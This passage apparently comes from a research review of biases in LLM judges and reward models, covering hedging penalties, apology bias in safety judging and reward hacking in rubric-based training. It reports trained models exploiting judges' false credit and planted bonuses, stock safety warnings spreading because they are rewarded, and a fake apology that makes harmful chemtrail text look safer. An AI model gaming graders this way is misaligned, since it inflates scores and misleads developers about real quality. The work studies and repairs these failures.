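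Lee and colleagues also tried warning the judges that such phrases may be deceptive, and asking them to reason before deciding. They report that both methods helped but didn't solve the problem. However, reasoning first made at least one result worse, as the drop in Llama-3-70B's acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers grew from 3.0 to 13.6 percentage points.

The effect was larger in a more realistic comparison, where both answers, one or neither could be correct. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers won 58.6% of comparisons with those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding uncertainty phrases to GPT-4o's answers alone cut its win rate to 22.8%, so a developer who relied on this judge would conclude that the weaker model was much better.

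### Reward models penalise doubt more than people do

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on the five reward models from their length experiments. Some answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others began "The answer is". They also set out how a grader that can do the task should rank the results:

correct ≥ correct with doubt ≥ incorrect with doubt ≥ incorrect

Under this ranking, a correct answer can score lower for expressing doubt, since the doubt is unnecessary, but an incorrect answer should score higher, because the doubt warns the reader. All five reward models instead gave higher scores to incorrect answers that expressed no doubt. Their accuracy in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt.

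A good grader should also prefer high stated confidence only when the answer is right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to responses with higher stated confidence, whether people had preferred or rejected those responses. Fein and colleagues tested reward models with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high". The correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the right answer was at most 0.35, and about zero for DeBERTa.

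Reward models could have learned some of this dislike from human preferences, but probably not all of it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found uncertainty phrases in 4.47% of the answers that people preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. If only one answer in each pair had such a phrase, that answer won about 47% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model in the same study gave uncertainty phrases an average score of −1.86. The 0.12 and −1.86 aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the reward model exaggerated a weak preference, much as other reward models did with jargon.

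These results are consistent with the human comparison in EMBER. Lee and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct, and the phrasing didn't sway them. In preference data, people choose the answer they like better, and they seem to slightly prefer answers that don't express doubt.

### A penalty that disappeared and a preference that didn't

Most of this research is in English, and languages differ in how people express doubt. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) therefore introduces PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark of 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer in each language, and each answer comes in an assertive and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items. The assertive version just states the answer, and the hedged version puts a phrase such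 as "I think" or "probably" in front of it.

A pilot with five questions seemed to confirm the penalty for hedging. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some templates, especially the Hindi ones, were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates, added automatic checks and built the full benchmark.

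The penalty for single answers then disappeared. GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones, a difference of one answer in 1,280. Seven of the ten remaining errors had nothing to do with hedging and came from a question whose supposedly incorrect answer gave "Luna" for the Moon.

EMBER's main results don't include GPT-4o-mini, and "I think" is a much milder phrase than "I cannot provide a definitive answer". Either difference could explain why the penalty appears in one study and not in the other, so it doesn't follow that bad templates also caused EMBER's penalty.

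The results were very different when GPT-4o-mini compared two answers:

| Answers compared | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge almost always chose the assertive one, even though it could have declared a tie. It hardly ever chose an assertive but incorrect answer over a correct one. Datta and Baitalik conclude that assertiveness works as a tie-breaker.

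When both answers were correct, preferring the assertive one was consistent with Fein and colleagues' ranking. The judge had the reference answer, which showed that the doubt was unnecessary. The pairs of incorrect answers are more revealing, because there the hedge should have helped. GPT-4o-mini declared a tie in most of these pairs, but when it chose, it picked the assertive answer about four times out of five. That looks more like a preference for assertive wording than a judgment about whether the doubt was appropriate.

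The result comes from one judge and one prompt, and Datta and Baitalik had no human ratings for comparison. They point out that short factual answers are normally stated without hedging. A judge might penalize "probably" less in advice about a medical symptom or a contract.

### What comparisons add to small differences

A pairwise choice can turn a tiny difference into a consistent preference. Suppose a judge would give the plain answer 9.2 out of 10 and the hedged one 9.0. If it can only mark each answer correct or incorrect, it marks both correct. If it has to give whole numbers, it gives both a 9. But if it has to pick the better answer, it can pick the plain one every time.

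Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, observed this pattern in four open models. They made pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well and told the judges to assess only that. The judges gave both answers equal scores in 85–93% of cases when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly.

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answer a judge had rejected in a more assertive style. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in 35.5% of direct comparisons, but in only 9.0% of cases when they scored the answers separately. Part of that gap may arise because a seven-point scale is coarse, so a small improvement often doesn't change which answer ranks higher.

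Comparing two answers may also draw a judge's attention to the wrong things. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) examined the judge's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise decisions. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer but chose it anyway.

Separate scoring is more accurate on some pairs and less accurate on others. On pairs designed so that the worse answer looked good, Jeong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was right 78.1% of the time when it scored answers separately and 68.0% when it compared them directly. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, direct comparison was more accurate, at 67.2% against 61.7%. Direct comparison helps a judge detect both real and superficial differences.

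The choice of method matters a great deal if developers use the verdicts as training data. Separate yes/no verdicts on the correct answers in PolyJudge-Uncertain would provide almost no training signal for or against hedging, while the pairwise verdicts would provide a very strong signal against it. If each tie counts as half a win, the assertive answer wins 99.84% of the time. To reproduce that rate under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model would need a score difference of about 6.5, compared with only 0.6 for the closing question in the invented shirt scores.

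The penalty might also spread to cases where hedges are most useful. GPT-4o-mini had a reference answer and preferred assertive wording mainly when both answers were correct. A reward model trained on its choices would have no reference answer, so on hard questions it often couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and would probably penalise hedges anyway. A language model trained with that reward model would then learn to sound certain whether or not it was likely to be right.

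This prediction goes beyond what Datta and Baitalik measured, but it fits a finding in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Models trained on human preferences used more certainty phrases than uncertainty phrases, whereas models without this training used more uncertainty phrases.

### An apology that makes an answer look safer

Other phrases can make a judge more likely to prefer a response. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 LLM judges pairs of responses to prompts about harmful subjects, such as misinformation and self-harm, and asked which response was safer. To test the effect of an apology, they added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged. In one example, the apology comes before a list of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

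The first test compared each response with an apologetic version of it, so the right verdict was always a tie. The share of comparisons that the apologetic version won, minus the share that the original won, was 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 83 with GPT-4o and 46 with Claude 3 Sonnet. It was only −2 with Command R Plus, but −49 with Command R, which picked the original much more often.

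The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 13 with GPT-4o, but lowered it by 8 with Command R. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also took majority votes from panels of three or more judges. The best panel, chosen partly so that its members' biases would offset each other, was much less sensitive than most single judges but still favoured apologies.

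An apology of this kind signals a refusal rather than uncertainty about the answer, so it isn't a hedge. Models often apologise when they refuse harmful requests, so the phrase usually comes with a safe response. Here the refusal was false, because the harmful text followed it. The study shows that a stock phrase can change a judge's verdict when the substance stays the same, but it doesn't show that judges reward expressions of uncertainty.

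The same experiment included one of the few controlled tests of a generic closing question. Adding "Is there anything else I can help you with?" changed win rates between models by no more than 2 points for any judge. When judges compared the same response with and without the question, the effect ranged from −17 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to +10 for Claude 3 Haiku. The judges showed no general preference for a polite closing question, but they were assessing safety, and a judge of helpfulness might respond differently.

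### Could a grader told to value humility reward hedges?

Judges favored the apology when assessing safety and penalized expressions of doubt when assessing correctness. A judge told to look for humility or open-mindedness might therefore reward "I think", because the phrase often accompanies those qualities. Reply A could then score higher for a hedge that doesn't help the pupil check the price. No one seems to have tested this hypothesis directly.

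Some graders have instructions that could lead them to reward the look of helping people think. The judge prompt in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) treats hedging, such as "I think" and "it depends", as a positive feature on a scale from 0 to 4, because it makes the other person less inclined to argue. The prompt also tells the judge to give little or no credit for "empty filler with no real limit on certainty". A judge that followed this instruction well would ignore at least some useless hedges, but tests are needed to show whether judges can make that distinction.

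*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) uses GPT-5 to judge the humility of AI agents that encounter conflicting information. It then adds an instruction about humility to the agents' prompts and measures their accuracy and humility again. Because the instruction changes the agents' behaviour as a whole, a higher humility score wouldn't show whether the judge was responding to better handling of the conflict or just to humbler wording.

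The closest evidence for a reversal comes from He and colleagues, who reported a suspected bias toward invented confidence figures in reward models, which had no instruction to value humility. The bias may arise because a precise-looking hedge sounds more expert than "I'm not sure", which can sound ignorant.

EduFair-Bench partially checked how a judge scores gentle correction, the only criterion on which the judge and the annotators agreed perfectly. But the judge was supposed to reward gentleness, and EduFair-Bench didn't vary the tone of the tutors' messages while keeping the content fixed. A researcher could test whether a gentle tone also raises scores for teaching by adding "You might want to check this, but" to a message that gives away the answer and seeing whether its scaffolding score rises.

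## Rubric criteria that can be met by form alone

A developer who wants a tutor to make pupils think can write that aim into a rubric, but an LLM judge has to mark each criterion from the text of the reply. Reply A's "What do you think?" meets the criterion "The reply asks the pupil a question", which is easy to mark, but the reply fails a harder-to-mark criterion about what the pupil still has to work out. The wording of the criteria therefore partly determines whether training on a rubric teaches a model to help pupils think or only to sound as if it does.

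### What the criteria say

The tone criterion in EduFair-Bench gives credit for "hedging, praise before correction, normalization, or guiding question", and any one of the four is enough. "Good try, but the shirt cost £50" passes because it puts praise before the correction, though it leaves the student nothing to do. Only the guiding question concerns what the student might work out, and a tutor can pass without asking one. The criterion is reasonable for judging tone but would be a poor reward for teaching.

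ClinTutor-R1's criterion is whether the tutor's turn ends in an open, thought-provoking question. Ending with "What do you think?" is enough to meet the formal part of this, since the question is open and comes last. The judge has to guess whether the question will provoke thought, because the student hasn't replied yet. Reply B would also fail the criterion because it is phrased as an instruction, even though it gives the pupil something to work out.

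PEARL scores Socratic guidance and metacognitive facilitation (helping students monitor their own thinking). Because both terms describe kinds of help, they are harder to satisfy by accident than criteria that describe kinds of sentence. But a judge may still recognise them by their usual phrasing, such as "How did you get that?"

IntentRL, by contrast, counts question marks to limit how many questions the model asks. This can prevent a long string of questions, but it doesn't distinguish a useful question like "What fraction of the old price is left?" from an empty one like "What do you think?" It also misses tasks phrased as instructions.

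AskBench comes closer to judging a question's purpose, because it penalises questions that don't target a missing item. If the sign in the shop says "up to 20% off", the missing item is the actual discount, which "How much was taken off this shirt?" targets and "What do you think?" does not. This works for clarifying questions because somebody can list in advance what a request leaves out. A tutoring version would need a list of the steps the pupil hasn't yet taken, like the argument that Al-Hossami and Bunescu plan before their tutor asks anything.

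### The argument in four premises

Rewards for markers could teach a model the manner of a good tutor without the help. The argument goes like this:

1. The criterion gives credit for the marker, whether or not the reply supports reasoning.
2. The marker is easier for the model to produce than the support.
3. Training finds the easier way to earn the credit.
4. Nothing else in the reward makes the easier way costly.

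If all four are true, a model can raise its reward by adding markers and has little reason to add support. Most of the evidence comes from medical and scientific answers, so applying it to tutoring is an inference. In those answers, the easy additions include the names of conditions and advice to see a doctor.

### How often judges credit what isn't there

One possible objection to the first premise is that the judge is at fault rather than the criterion. Any sensible reading of "thought-provoking" excludes "What do you think?", so a better judge would not give credit for it. The EduFair-Bench judge gave credit for an empty question despite an explicit exclusion, which is a reason for caution, but this is only one case.

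*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes on a large scale. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge that set the rewards was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the model's answers against the same criteria. When the training judge newly credited an answer with meeting a criterion, the researchers counted that credit as false if all three stronger models rejected it.

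With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that was false rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Some of the credit counted as false under GPT-OSS-120B may reflect mistakes by the three stronger models, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as they did.

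Mahmoud and colleagues also used language models to classify the 53,447 false credits by cause. In 32.9% of them, the criterion had two requirements and the judge checked only one. In another 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but left out the reason or qualification that the criterion required. The proportions of these causes were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes.

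Criteria for good teaching often have two requirements. EduFair-Bench's scaffolding criterion, for example, requires the tutor to give the pupil a task without leaking the answer. A judge that checks only for the task will credit a question that the tutor has already answered. A better judge would make this mistake less often, but it would still have to credit Reply A under a criterion like "asks the pupil a question", because that criterion doesn't exclude empty questions.

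### What a mention is worth

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the incentives in a medical rubric before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed under the usual weighted sum of criteria. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both edits could still score higher. For comparison, paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point.

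However, adding relevant substance that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, about three times as much as merely naming an item. Naming an item therefore gains more reward for the effort only if it is much easier to do. The paper argues that it often is, because correctly deciding how urgently someone needs care takes clinical reasoning that the model lacks, while reminding them to drink water takes almost none. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how difficult either edit was.

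There is some evidence against the second premise. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric into the untrained model's prompt, its score from the three stronger judges rose from 0.25 to 0.75. In the run they compared, training without the rubric in the prompt never raised the score above 0.38. This could mean that the model could already write good answers and lacked only a description of what they should contain. But about half the rubric's weight was on specific factual statements, so a model given the rubric could copy much of the content from it.

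A tutor told to "ask what fraction of the old price is left" could also ask a good question without effort, because somebody else would have found the pupil's missing step. Without that instruction, the tutor has to find the step itself, so the second premise is quite plausible for tutoring. It may be false for other tasks. Naming an item without analysing it earned no detectable credit under the writing or science rubrics. The science criteria required work such as going through a derivation.

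### Planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the third premise by giving a judge biases on purpose. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other looks for a chosen feature and gives a bonus if it is there:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

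Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the model started earning the bonus instead of doing the task better. The planted features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with one feature at a time, on general instructions and on health questions.

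The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The table shows the step at which exploitation began, judged by the size of the bonus and by how many high-scoring answers had the feature. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Training task | Planted feature | Early odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
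|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the model found a feature sooner in training if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on the real task makes such a feature more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. If they are right, a model could easily find a bonus for asking questions, since good tutors ask many. But six runs are too few to establish the pattern.

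How easily the model could produce a feature also mattered. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. The fixed format also spread much more slowly than the others once the model had started to exploit it.

The hacking reduced the quality of the answers. On the health benchmark HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for blessing phrases, the score reached only 43.2, and with a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

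In the two remaining settings, the model never found the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues think this is because it rarely produced blessing phrases when following instructions, or the fixed format when answering health questions. Training can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes. This limit does little to prevent training from reinforcing empty questions, because assistants already end some answers with "Anything else?"

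Real judges may not have a bias as large or consistent as CHERRL's planted bonus of 0.5. CHERRL shows what training does with a bias but doesn't measure how common such biases are. The false credits in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues are better evidence on that point, because nobody planted them and GPT-4o-mini gave more of them as training went on.

Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent to detect the problem from training logs. It compares early answers with late ones and looks for shortcuts. Its best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately detected no hacking in three of the six.

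### Winning on the rubric and losing without it

The fourth premise is about the rest of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what they check. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The table shows how often the model's answers met each kind before and after training on the medical questions, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B.

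| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
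| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety warnings gained the most. One criterion for these warnings is met if the answer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything. That advice can be added to almost any medical answer, so this result comes closest to showing a hedge spreading because a rubric rewards it. The warnings may still have been useful in many of these answers.

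Some presence-based criteria require the answer to include specific facts. One, for example, requires it to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The 90.2% figure therefore measures how much of the reward depends on including things, only some of which are mere form.

The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. By majority vote, with ties excluded, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%, and judging with and without the rubric produced the same winner on only 27.8% of prompts.

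The judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more claims, and so more wrong ones. However, the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many presence-based criteria an answer met.

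These judges were instructed to score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter answer with none. This probably counted against the trained model, which produced long lists of that kind more often than the original model did. Mahmoud and colleagues also stress that their evidence is correlational and doesn't prove that the presence-based criteria caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a second check with a different model and standard. Training Qwen3-4B on a medical rubric raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An LLM judge scored the answers against both sets. One of the physicians' criteria requires that a referral not be buried in a long text. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more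 than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics fail to mention important faults. This paper argues that the usual weighted sum of the criteria is also a problem, because it lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since in a version of the training that shortened the answers by 42%, the score on the physicians' criteria was 27.1, barely higher than before.

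The same kind of training improved writing. On comparable measures, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, and two LLM judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The paper doesn't explain why writing improved. Since training on a sum of criteria can produce better answers, the four premises have to be checked for each rubric.

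Tutoring rewards may also include penalties that stop some replies from scoring well on form alone. Reply A would lose credit for its £50 under the penalties that Macina and colleagues used for errors and leaked solutions. But a tutor that only ever wrote "What do you think?" would avoid both penalties. To penalise that reply, the reward also needs to depend on whether the pupil makes progress.

### Whether empty questions spread in training

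None of these training studies shows empty reflective questions becoming more common under a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked length, factual claims and types of criteria, but not questions. The biases in CHERRL did not include a preference for questions or invitations to reflect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested single answers and leaves conversations where clarifying questions are essential to later work.

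The closest findings are that safety warnings and blessing phrases became more common when they were rewarded. Both are stock phrases that fit many answers. "What do you think?" would quite likely spread the same way, but a model could also learn to ask better questions if its judge could tell them apart from stock ones well enough.

To test this directly, a developer could train two copies of a tutor on the same problems, one with "ends in an open question" in its rubric and one without. At regular intervals during training, people would mark which of the tutors' questions left the pupil a step to do. If the criterion rewards form alone, the first tutor should ask more questions than the second, and a falling share of them should leave the pupil any work.

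### Repairing the rubric

An obvious fix is to add negative criteria, such as "the tutor answers its own question". Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing targeted negative criteria but did not test any. ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, has a similar feature. It sorts the criteria into groups and gives each group a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the group's credit.

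The clauses worked as intended on edited answers. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. When the criteria were grouped without clauses, the reward fell by only 1.4. The clauses had a small effect in training. The model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria with them and 34.5 without them, a difference that could easily be due to variation between runs. Negative criteria are also limited because, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, it is much easier for a rubric to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

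ProRubric's main change is the grouping. Instead of adding up the criteria one by one, it gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group without triggering its failure clause, and 0 otherwise.

The tutoring rubric from the shirt example has three criteria: the information is correct, the reply asks a question, and the reply leaves the last step to the pupil. If the three criteria are weighted equally and summed, adding a question always earns one third of the full score. If the second and third criteria form a group, the question earns two thirds when the reply also leaves the last step and nothing when it doesn't. For a tutor that leaves the last step in one reply out of ten, adding a question earns about 0.07 of the full score on average.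 The tutor can then gain more by leaving the last step to the pupil.

However, grouping lowers both replies from two thirds to one third. That is right for Reply A but wrong for Reply B, which loses credit because it leaves the last step undone without asking a question. Under grouping, a question earns nothing on its own, but a reply can't get the group's credit without one. Grouping works well when every criterion describes something the answer needs, but it can't fix a criterion that describes only a marker.

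In the medical experiments, grouping the original criteria without rewriting them raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, and the full ProRubric raised it to 36.8. It also slightly improved the score on the detailed criteria, from 32.1 to 35.0. But giving partial credit within groups worked about as well (36.3), as did having the judge read the whole list and give a single score (36.7). The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from making the groups all-or-nothing. All of these versions scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, and its model's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

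In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria unchanged but randomly ignored some of them at each training step, to stop any one shortcut from earning a reward every time. At a given step, they scored all answers to a prompt on the same subset of criteria so that the scores remained comparable. During ordinary training on scientific questions, answers had turned into templates of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

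The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for the rewards and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the answers on other benchmarks. When training used all the criteria, the scores Claude gave rose, peaked and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. For an 8-billion-parameter model, ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score from Claude late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, they fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 when training used all the criteria. Ignoring 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than ignoring none.

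One shouldn't expect too much from dropout, because it makes a single-criterion shortcut a less reliable way to earn the reward but leaves it worth as much, on average, as a broader improvement. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point because of four criteria worth a quarter of a point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average half a point, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this difference in reliability as an intuition for the gains, not as an established explanation.

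Overlapping criteria weaken even this effect. Suppose "What do you think?" earns credit under two criteria, one for questions and one for invitations to reflect. Dropping each with a probability of one half would remove both rewards at only a quarter of the steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which in this example would remove both rewards at half the steps. This improved Claude's scores further at every model size. But if form alone can meet every criterion about teaching, whichever of them remain at a given step will still reward form.

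Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tried to find weaknesses in rubrics before training. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric. A second confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A third revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer approves. In one example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks under the original rubric. The revised rubric also checks the location.

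The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it scored the better of two answers higher. RubricArmor's rubrics did so in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing the bad answers. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

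The method might generate Reply A as an attack on the shirt rubric, then add a requirement that the pupil still has something to work out. It would do so only if the second model rated leaving the pupil nothing to work out as a serious defect. If that model also favours replies that end with a question, it will rate Reply A as good and the rubric won't change. None of the tests concerned teaching, so they don't show how often this would happen.

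### Rewriting one criterion

ClinTutor-R1's criterion can be turned from the form of the question to the work it leaves. Instead of "the turn ends in an open, thought-provoking question", a judge could receive this:

*Name one step towards the answer that the student has not yet taken and that this reply leaves for them to do. Give credit only if the reply does not state the result of that step or make it trivial, and if it gives the student something new to work with.*

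Reply A fails because it does the division and states the price. Reply B passes even though it has no question mark, because the pupil now knows that £40 is the part that remains but still has to work out what fraction is left. "What fraction of the old price is left after 20% off?" also passes, because the pupil learns which quantity to look for. "What do you think?" fails because it gives the pupil nothing new, even though it leaves every step to them. The tutor who asked why a fluid is called "supercritical" and then gave the reason would also get no credit.

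The new criterion has several requirements, and judges often check only one. It would be safer to ask for separate verdicts on whether the reply leaves the student a step, avoids giving it away, and adds something useful, and to give credit only if all three are positive. Making the judge name the step also lets a human reviewer check it. If the judge writes "the student must reflect on the answer", the reviewer can see that it hasn't found a step.

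The criterion should apply only when the person wants to learn. Even then, what counts as "trivial" depends on what the pupil already knows. "Now divide 40 by 0.8" leaves work for a pupil who is still learning to divide by decimals, but almost none for one with a calculator. The judge can only infer from earlier messages which case applies, whereas a reward based on a post-test would depend on what the pupil could do afterwards.

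## Removing the bias or measuring the effect on the person

Even with a better criterion, a judge still has to guess from the text what a pupil will do next. Developers can instead edit a reward model to remove any bonus it gives Reply A for asking "What do you think?" Or they can stop scoring the reply, give the pupil the coat problem, and reward the tutor only if the pupil can solve it.

### Editing a reward model's response to chosen features

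In its last step, a reward model usually computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal representation h, plus a constant. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the weights w, so they don't have to retrain the reward model.

They first find each feature inside h by training a small network on about 54,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. The network compresses the difference between the two answers' representations into a set of numbers, with one number reserved for each of seven features. The number for length must track the difference in word count and move in the right direction when a language model lengthens or shortens an answer. Another number captures whatever all the rewrites have in common, which should include the kind of tidying that Reber and colleagues found.

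The next step is to work out how to change w. For each feature, they compute the direction C in which h tends to move as the feature's number rises, and then reduce the weights along it:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. With λ = 0.5, it changes the score half as much as before. Setting λ = 1 gives the same scores as removing the direction C from h, which is how Fein and colleagues corrected for length. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each feature, using the value that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

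Finally, they choose which edits to apply to a new collection of answers. They rank the features by how closely the scores vary with each one and by how much its edit would change the scores. Neither ranking requires knowing which answers people preferred. The stronger version of the method, BiasReducer-M, combines up to four edits.

CIRM, the method Shinoda and colleagues tested on the autumn-leaves example, works deeper inside the reward model. They ran 500 benchmark examples through the model and looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with a feature such as the number of exclamation marks. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median values, as if every answer had a typical amount of the feature. In the autumn example, this lowered the incorrect answer's score to −3.1250 and the correct one's to −3.0625. The correct answer now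 scores higher, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives it only about a 52% chance of being preferred.

The third method reweights the training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how a reward model's errors on a benchmark would change if each training pair counted for slightly more, which they call the pair's susceptibility. They sample many slightly different versions of the trained model and check whether the versions that do worse on the training pair also do worse on the benchmark. If so, giving the pair more weight should reduce the benchmark errors. The researchers then specify the changes they want, calculate the pair weights that should produce those changes, and retrain the reward model.

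All three studies used RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the incorrect answer has it in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer before and after the change.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
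|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasReducer-M | Average of five | – | – | 52.5% → 60.8% |
| CIRM | GRM (2B) | 86.7% → 86.2% | 71.5% → 71.9% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| CIRM | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| Patterning | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

The studies used different reward models and didn't all average the benchmark's subjects in the same way, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

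Patterning lowered accuracy on the Easy pairs by about 14 points and raised it on the Hard pairs by about the same amount. The reward model still does better when style favours the correct answer, but the gap fell from 45 points to 17. Its accuracy on the Normal pairs hardly changed, so it became less sensitive to style without getting better at recognising correct answers. A version with more detailed targets raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3.

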